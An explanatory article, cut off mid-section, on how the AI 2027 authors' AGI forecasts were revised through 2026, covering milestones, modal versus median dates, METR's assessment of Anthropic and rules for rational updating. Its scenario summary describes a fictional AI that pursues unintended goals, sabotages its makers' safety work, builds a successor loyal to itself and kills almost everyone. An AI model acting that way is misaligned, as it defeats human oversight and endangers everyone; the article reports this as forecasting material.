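# Publicly revising forecasts of when AGI or AI catastrophe will arrive

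## What did AI 2027 forecast, and what do its numbers mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers have no settled method for predicting when a company will build it, but many publish dates for AGI or for a catastrophe it might cause, and they often revise those dates in public. A revision may reflect new evidence, correct a mistake in the earlier forecast, or only clarify what the forecaster meant. Anyone who planned around the first date has reason to care which of these happened.

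*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent example of a publicly revised forecast. The scenario, published on 3 April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes how an AI company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) by the end of 2027. The authors have since moved their dates later and then earlier again. Judging those changes requires knowing what they originally forecast, and the title is a poor guide to that.

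### The authors and the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a shorter scenario in which he foresaw large training budgets and American controls on chip exports but got many other things wrong. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

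The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 AI agents are useful but clumsy. By early 2026 OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 50% faster with Agent-1 than it would without AI. Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027, which narrows the American lead and intensifies the race between the two countries. Agent-3 follows in March and codes better than the best human engineers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns while other parts of research remain slow. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and the speed-up is about fiftyfold. Agent-4 has also developed goals in training that OpenBrain did not intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks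 their memo to the press, and in October a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and superintelligence arrives by December 2027. AI directs a growing robot economy until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing, and researchers shut Agent-4 down and train more transparent models to replace it. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and serves its makers, leaving a very small group of people in control of it.

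The scenario has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027 and, in one ending only, human extinction in 2030. The two dates are easy to confuse. The authors did not regard the happier ending as a safe plan. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that they had tried to write a version in which a longer slowdown gave researchers ample time, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

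The scenario reached far more people than forecasts of this kind usually do. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox wrote a year later that millions had read it, including US Vice President Vance. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Kokotajlo for its podcast, described the scenario as a "narrative forecast".

### What the authors said about uncertainty on the day

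In the original preface, Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that "much of this is guesswork". In a longer note at the end of 2026 in the story, they explained why readers should trust the second half less than the first. For 2025 and 2026, they had mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, the AIs in the story accelerate AI research, and the authors called those dynamics "inherently much less predictable". They described the pace of events within 2027 as roughly their median guess, and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster.

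That "median" was for how fast AI would go from a good engineer to better than everyone at everything, not for the year this would start. In a footnote, the authors wrote that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the scenario's, and that the story showed "something like our mode". The footnote survives in a copy of the launch text posted by Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum. In the same text, the authors gave medians of 2028 to 2030 for a superhuman coder, the first big milestone, and most likely years of 2027 to 2028.

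In his launch-day post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander asked whether the team really expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case.

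AI 2027 came with specific public caveats from the first day, but they were in a footnote, an expandable box and a companion post, while the year was in the title. People disputed whether this was good enough, and in November 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the top of the page.

### The milestones

"AGI by 2027" could refer to several different events. The authors split the path into four, and dated each one in the race ending:

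| Milestone | Meaning in April 2025 | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
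| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its milestones in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new and more elaborate forecasting model. The first is now the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The AI Futures Project says an AC exists once a leading AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for coding. This requirement is somewhat weaker than the one for the old superhuman coder. A SAR now means an AI that can take over AI research completely, so that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

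The new list also includes TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In their tables of revisions, these authors use AGI to mean TED-AI. The distinction matters when comparing their forecasts, because a company could have an AC and still need people to choose its experiments. In April 2025, Lifland placed AGI a year after the superhuman coder.

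### A story, a model and a judgement

A forecaster can give three different dates for the same milestone. The first is the date in the scenario, and the second is the output of a mathematical model. The third comes from the all-things-considered forecast, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster actually holds after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out.

The scenario's date for the superhuman coder depends heavily on the assumption that progress accelerates. It builds on work by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. According to the launch text that Manuel copied, the horizon in the story begins at 30 minutes, the first doubling takes four months, and each doubling is 15% easier than the last. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of a little over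 a year. A working year of 2,000 hours is 4,000 times the starting point, or about 12 doublings. At a steady four months each, these would take four years, from April 2025 to spring 2029. If each doubling instead takes 15% less time than the one before, all 12 take about 23 months and end in March 2027, two years earlier.

AI 2027 guesses that humans alone would need about three and a half years for the next step, from coder to researcher. It then assumes that AI would multiply the speed of research by 5 at the start of this step and by 25 at the end, with the multiplier rising exponentially in between. Averaged over the whole step, this shortens the work about tenfold, to roughly four months, though the scenario allows five.

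Those are single paths. The model itself ran many simulations with different values for each uncertain quantity, producing a spread of dates with a median of 2028 and a most likely year of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026, warns that running the model once with every quantity set to its middle value can produce a noticeably different date from the median of all the simulations.

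Lifland then adjusted the output by hand. Two versions of the April 2025 model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for the chance that the model was flawed or had left something out. On publication day, his name was also attached to a story that used the date March 2027. These dates don't contradict each other, but comparing the story's date with a personal forecast he made in a later year would make any shift toward later dates look much larger than it was.

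The story did not simply follow the model's output either. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timelines work late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the numbers served mainly to explain their reasoning. He also described a problem that any detailed scenario faces. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 is about 63%. A story in which each month went as expected would therefore have too few drastic events. The team aimed for the most likely version of the main points and filled in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

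### Modal year and median date

The modal year is the year a forecaster considers most likely for an event. The median date is the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. For AGI, the median is usually later than the mode, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away.

A worked example makes the size of the gap visible. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's uncertainty about the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail. Let the peak lie 2.25 years out, in mid-2027, and the median 3.5 years out, in autumn 2028. In a lognormal distribution the median is e^μ, the peak is e^(μ−σ²) and the mean is e^(μ+σ²/2). Then:

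- σ² = ln(3.5 / 2.25) = 0.442, so σ = 0.665.
- The mean is 3.5 × e^0.221 = 4.4 years, which falls in August 2029.
- The end of 2027 is 2.75 years out. The probability of arrival by then is Φ(ln(2.75 / 3.5) / 0.665) = Φ(−0.363), or about 36%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

This forecaster gives 14% to 2026, 21% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and 23% to the years after 2030. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster still sees a 79% chance that AGI will arrive in some other year. "My most likely year is 2027", "I expect it around late 2028" and "on average, 2029" would all be honest summaries of the same belief. Comparing the mode from one forecast with the median from another would therefore show an apparent slip of more than a year even if nobody had changed their mind.

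Kokotajlo reportedly put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at roughly 40% when the scenario came out. That is close to the figure in the example, and "2028" is a vague enough median to account for the difference. Moving the median from autumn to the middle of 2028, with the peak unchanged, gives 39%. Alexander's "80th percentile" implies a lower chance, about 20%, that events move at least as fast as in the story. That makes sense as a description of the whole team, since its other members expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did.

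### Four ways to change a forecast

An *update* is a change of forecast caused by new evidence or the passage of time. In July 2022, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050, after AI systems improved much faster than he had predicted on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge.

A *correction* is a change made to fix a mistake that was already in a forecast, or in how its author presented it, when it was published. When Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, he cited both corrections to the team's timelines model and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down. The part of the move due to that evidence is an update. The AI Futures Project gives only the combined two-year shift, so an outsider cannot tell how much of it came from the error.

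A *clarification* restates what the forecaster meant without changing the forecast. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a November 2025 disclaimer that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. They had already said both in the launch footnote.

A *retraction* publicly withdraws an earlier claim and tells people to stop relying on it. It can cover a whole forecast or one piece of the reasoning. After AI 2027 was published, a critic who writes as titotal persuaded its authors to withdraw one of their arguments for the accelerating trend, though they did not withdraw the scenario. The argument rested on the difference between the models companies release and those they keep for internal use.

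## How have the AI 2027 authors' dates moved?

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates much earlier between 2018 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The table lists the medians they reported. The medians up to January 2026 come from a history the AI Futures Project compiled that month. The later ones come from three updates: the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in April, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) in August, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) on 10 November. The November update was still their latest in early December.

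| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | AGI | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | AGI | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | 2027, then 2028 in February | 2032 |
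| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |
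| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all the authors) |

Some of these entries are less precise than they look. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Lifland later converted those figures into medians. Kokotajlo's November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", which may not arrive at the same time as AGI. The April 2026 AGI dates are inferred from the authors' statement that their AGI medians had moved about a year and a half sooner. Kokotajlo's "2030" and "December 2030" may be the same estimate, stated more precisely the second time.

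### Before the scenario

In 2022, the year he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo's median reached 2027. It stayed there until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo thought he probably found this persuasive because of events such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

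Lifland began with a much later date, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2038 and then 2035, but his guesses include the release of GPT-4 and time spent around people who expected AGI sooner. He moved to 2032 in December 2024 because early versions of the team's model gave sooner dates than he had expected, and because AI did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering.

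In the roughly four years before AI 2027 came out, Lifland brought his median forward by 29 years. The later delay that made the news, from 2031 to 2035, was much smaller.

### Later dates in 2025

In August 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 after discussing timelines with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose analysis he broadly agreed with. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Lifland moved to 2033 in July, partly because of mistakes in the team's first model, and to 2035 in November after seeing intermediate results from its replacement.

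The AI Futures Project published that replacement, the AI Futures Model, on 31 December 2025. It uses METR's time-horizon measurements to estimate how much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements) a company needs to build an AC. It then simulates how automating research would speed up further progress.

Lifland put the AC about 1.5 years later than the model's estimate and TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. He moved TED-AI earlier because the model left out AI speeding up hardware research and the wider economy. His date of January 2035 therefore assumed a later AC, but a shorter gap between the AC and TED-AI, than the model's output. The new model seems to have had less effect on Kokotajlo's date, which was already about 2030 before it came out.

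### Grading the scenario against events

Another way to forecast is to check how quickly events are following a published scenario, then stretch or shrink its remaining timeline to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

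OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI reached that level by October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, roughly one third of the scenario's pace.

Across all categories, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors considered that a worse guide. Individual results varied widely:

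- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story.
- METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the April 2025 model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors had originally displayed, which contained an error.
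- The speed-up that AI gives to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was in early 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the story's qualitative predictions were on pace.

In the story, the "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, so it begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. Dividing both numbers by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the authors' result. But they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, and allowing for this moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

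The authors later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in a note from July 2026 and to 70–90% in the August update. These figures are not fully comparable with the first one, because the authors had not only added new data but also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. They also counted some new misses. China had not merged its AI companies' efforts as it does in the story's mid-2026 chapter, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had barely moved. The authors were grading themselves, so their choice of metrics and weights deserves some caution, but they published the spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes, which lets others redo the calculations.

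### April 2026: coding agents improve faster

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at coding faster than the authors expected.

METR had issued a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend. Results for the new models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued that trend. The authors had based their forecast on the horizon doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

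Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an AC needs, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The threefold cut removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that brings his forecast forward by a little over six months, about a third of his total shift. This part of the shift came from his judgement of what the milestone requires, whereas the shorter doubling time came from measurements.

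The authors also cited commercial evidence. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. They gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the authors did.

### August 2026: similar dates from new methods

In August, both AC medians moved about half a year earlier, which the authors described as "slightly shorter". They had changed their methods more than their dates. Lifland and colleagues had become dissatisfied with forecasting from time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, and different assumptions can shift the forecast a great deal.

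They added two other methods and took a weighted mixture of all three. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift at which an AC exists, and the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles every D months, the wait is:

D × log₂[(A − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5. These values give log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. His own median was earlier, partly because in the full model the doublings can speed up as AI automates more of the work.

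Today's uplift is hard to measure. In a METR experiment, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4x in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2x to 4x moves the AC from May 2029 to September 2027.

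The other new method used revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The authors extended this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company with an AC. All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him somewhat more confident. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

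Lifland still reported much more uncertainty than Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for the possibility that a shortage of good training data would slow progress.

Starting with the August 2026 update, the authors forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. They had been unclear about this before. Some of them had assumed it, but their supporting documents implied otherwise. Comparisons between forecasts made before and after the update are therefore slightly imprecise.

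### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision is based mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks at the company, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

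METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

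Anthropic's unreleased models affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos, but he argued that the internal models rule out that reading.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders cannot properly check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors.

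### From twice the pace to a 1.7x speed-up

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. A simple calculation gives the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes it 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the result is 1.32. With 1.3 and 3, the values that would not have surprised METR, the results are 1.24 and 2.6.

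The 1.7x figure was far higher than the team had expected. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the team's, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The team calculated that the AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of AI 2027, although in February they had graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule. AI 2027's "50% faster" for early 2026 is not directly comparable, because it covers only algorithmic progress, while the 1.7x covers all progress, including gains from more computing power.

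A modest-sounding speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger one in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why, using the rounder case of progress that has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
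2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

Cotra called the last figure very uncertain, but noted that it was close to the 12x speed-up that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated coding uplift at 2x and guessed that an AC would correspond to 20x. Coding is only part of research, so the scales differ, but if the true figure is anywhere near 10x, his starting point was much too low.

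### What the extrapolations gave

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
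| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The straight-line method gives two dates because only one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The ECI method gives December if staff reports of AI's help are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, built a model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

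The authors got the February date by taking simulated futures from their existing model, discarding those without a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026, and looking at when a SAR arrived in the rest. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, they got a later date, because growth between May and November was slower in those futures than in most of the others.

Filtering works well if the model is sound and reality has followed one of its less likely paths. But an observation with a probability below 4% under the model also suggests that something in the model's structure may be wrong, which filtering cannot correct. The authors looked for explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

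Most of the methods depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or reports from Anthropic's staff, so their agreement is weaker support than six independent results would be. Extending the trends in research taste, staff-reported speed-up or automation leaves out any further acceleration from automating research, so the resulting dates may be too late. If employees exaggerate how much AI helps them, the dates based on their reports will be too early.

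### The new forecast and its conditions

After weighing these results, all the authors forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a SAR before 2029, so his date moved about a year or more earlier.

Lifland moved further. In August he didn't expect an AC until January 2030, and a SAR can do everything an AC can, so his AC date must have come forward by at least two years in 12 weeks. Kokotajlo has roughly returned to the 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 that he reportedly gave at the scenario's launch. Lifland had never forecast anything this soon. Even his launch-day median for the superhuman coder, an easier milestone, was later.

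The authors assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecast, but in the same post they called for one, preferably an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies do pause, the arrival of a SAR after 2027 will be little evidence against the forecast. The authors also warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

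The update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is more definite than its numbers, which put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that might follow once AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

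Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, made a "strong update" towards earlier automation of AI research but was less sure that an explosion would follow. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will eventually limit progress to several times today's pace, and the speed-up does not test this view. If it is right, the gap between a SAR and TED-AI could be longer than the authors expect.

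## When does a moving date show that the earlier forecast was wrong?

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in the nine months after AI 2027 came out, and by November 2026 he had moved it most or all of the way back. Each previous date may have been a mistake, but a date can also move because time has passed or new evidence has come in. Probability theory helps to tell these cases apart, since it limits how a sound forecast can change.

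### How a date recedes while nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 18% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is then about 3.5 years. If a year passes without AGI, the forecaster still sees an 18% chance in each coming year, so the median wait is still about 3.5 years. The median date therefore moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

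Most AGI forecasters don't think this way. They consider arrival in the next few months very unlikely and arrival a few years from now much more likely, as in the earlier lognormal example, which had its peak in mid-2027 and its median in autumn 2028. For them, waiting has little effect at first. Let F(t) be the probability of arrival within t years, m the median, and p the probability the forecaster had given to the period that has now passed without AGI. The new median, m′, must split the remaining probability, 1 − p, in half:

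F(m′) = p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2

The median therefore moves past an extra p/2 of probability. If f(m) is the probability per year around the median, the shift is roughly p / (2f(m)) years.

In the lognormal example, the chance of AGI in the first nine months was Φ(ln(0.75/3.5)/0.665), or about 1%, and f(m) is 0.17 per year. The median moves by 0.03 years, or 11 days. The effect grows as the forecaster waits through more likely periods:

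| Time since April 2025 without AGI | Shift in median, constant 18% a year | Shift in median, lognormal example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (January 2026) | 9 months | 11 days |
| 20 months (December 2026) | 20 months | 5 months |
| 33 months (end of 2027) | 33 months | 15 months |

Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years in the first nine months. If his beliefs resembled the lognormal example, waiting accounts for less than 2% of that move. A somewhat different curve would change the number of days that waiting adds, but waiting would still explain little of the move. Waiting alone would move the example's median to December 2030 only if p, the probability of AGI arriving within those nine months, were about 54%, which is too high for anyone whose median is in 2028.

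The rest of the shift must have come from evidence, corrections or changes of judgement. By a rough calculation, slower progress could account for much of it. Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Dividing the example's 3.5-year wait by 0.65 gives 5.4 years, so the wait would end in August 2030. At 75%, their estimate from July 2026, it would end in December 2029. Kokotajlo didn't calculate his date this way, and the grading came out after he had given it. But he had been saying since November 2025 that events were running behind the scenario.

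The passage of time alone can only move a forecast's median date later. Every 2026 revision to an earlier date therefore needed new evidence, a new method or a new judgement, and the forecasters gave reasons of all three kinds.

### Why a probability should not drift

A forecaster can expect their median date to move later, but they should not expect their probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2027, to rise or fall on average. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's probability.

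A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next change even when the expected change is zero, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Carlsmith (2023) shows why in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Suppose you are 99% sure that Trump has won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. But it will rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

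The same thing happens with AGI dates. In the lognormal example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 starts at 36%. There is a 13% chance that AGI arrives within the first 20 months, which would raise the figure to 100%. If it doesn't, the figure falls to 26%. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 36%, even though the forecaster was 87% sure that the figure would fall.

Nobody needs to publish a new date for AGI once it has arrived, so all the published revisions are made while it still hasn't. Published dates would therefore tend to move later even if every forecaster reasoned perfectly. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a similar example for catastrophe. Someone who sees a 1% risk every year until 2050, and none afterwards, will become less worried each year that nothing happens.

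Drift in a forecast is a mistake when the forecaster can predict its direction on average. Carlsmith wrote when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, and imagined someone who was 80% sure it would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their overall figure today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because GPT-6 seems distant and abstract, they guess that they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary version, which makes their overall figure 18%. They would then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale going through only if GPT-6 turns out scary. If it did, they would think the ticket was worth $50.

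Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together, these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he were facing them, and soon decided that 5% had been too low. This was a correction, because the number was already inconsistent with his other beliefs when he published it, and no new AI system had prompted the change.

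This reasoning works only if forecasters trust their later judgement. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate in advance.

The no-drift rule also limits how likely you can expect a large change to be. Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will grow x times. If you are at 10% and think there is a 30% chance you will later be at 50%, those cases alone bring the average of your possible future probabilities to at least 15%, above your current 10%.

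Lifland's forecasts rose by about this much. The AI Futures Project records that he gave transformative AI by 2036 slightly more than a 10% chance in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. By mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies roughly a 50% chance by about the same date. The milestones differ slightly, but if we treat them as the same, then in 2021 he should have expected only about a 20% chance of ever becoming so confident. Things with a 20% chance happen often, so the rise alone is weak evidence that his 2021 forecast was unreasonable. His shorter-term forecasts that had already resolved, such as his failed predictions for the two standard tests, are better evidence.

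### Do the forecasts move too much?

Repeated reversals are harder to justify than a single large change. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay considered someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the whole sequence has a probability of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a general test. Two quantities matter for a belief with probability π:

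- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in π.
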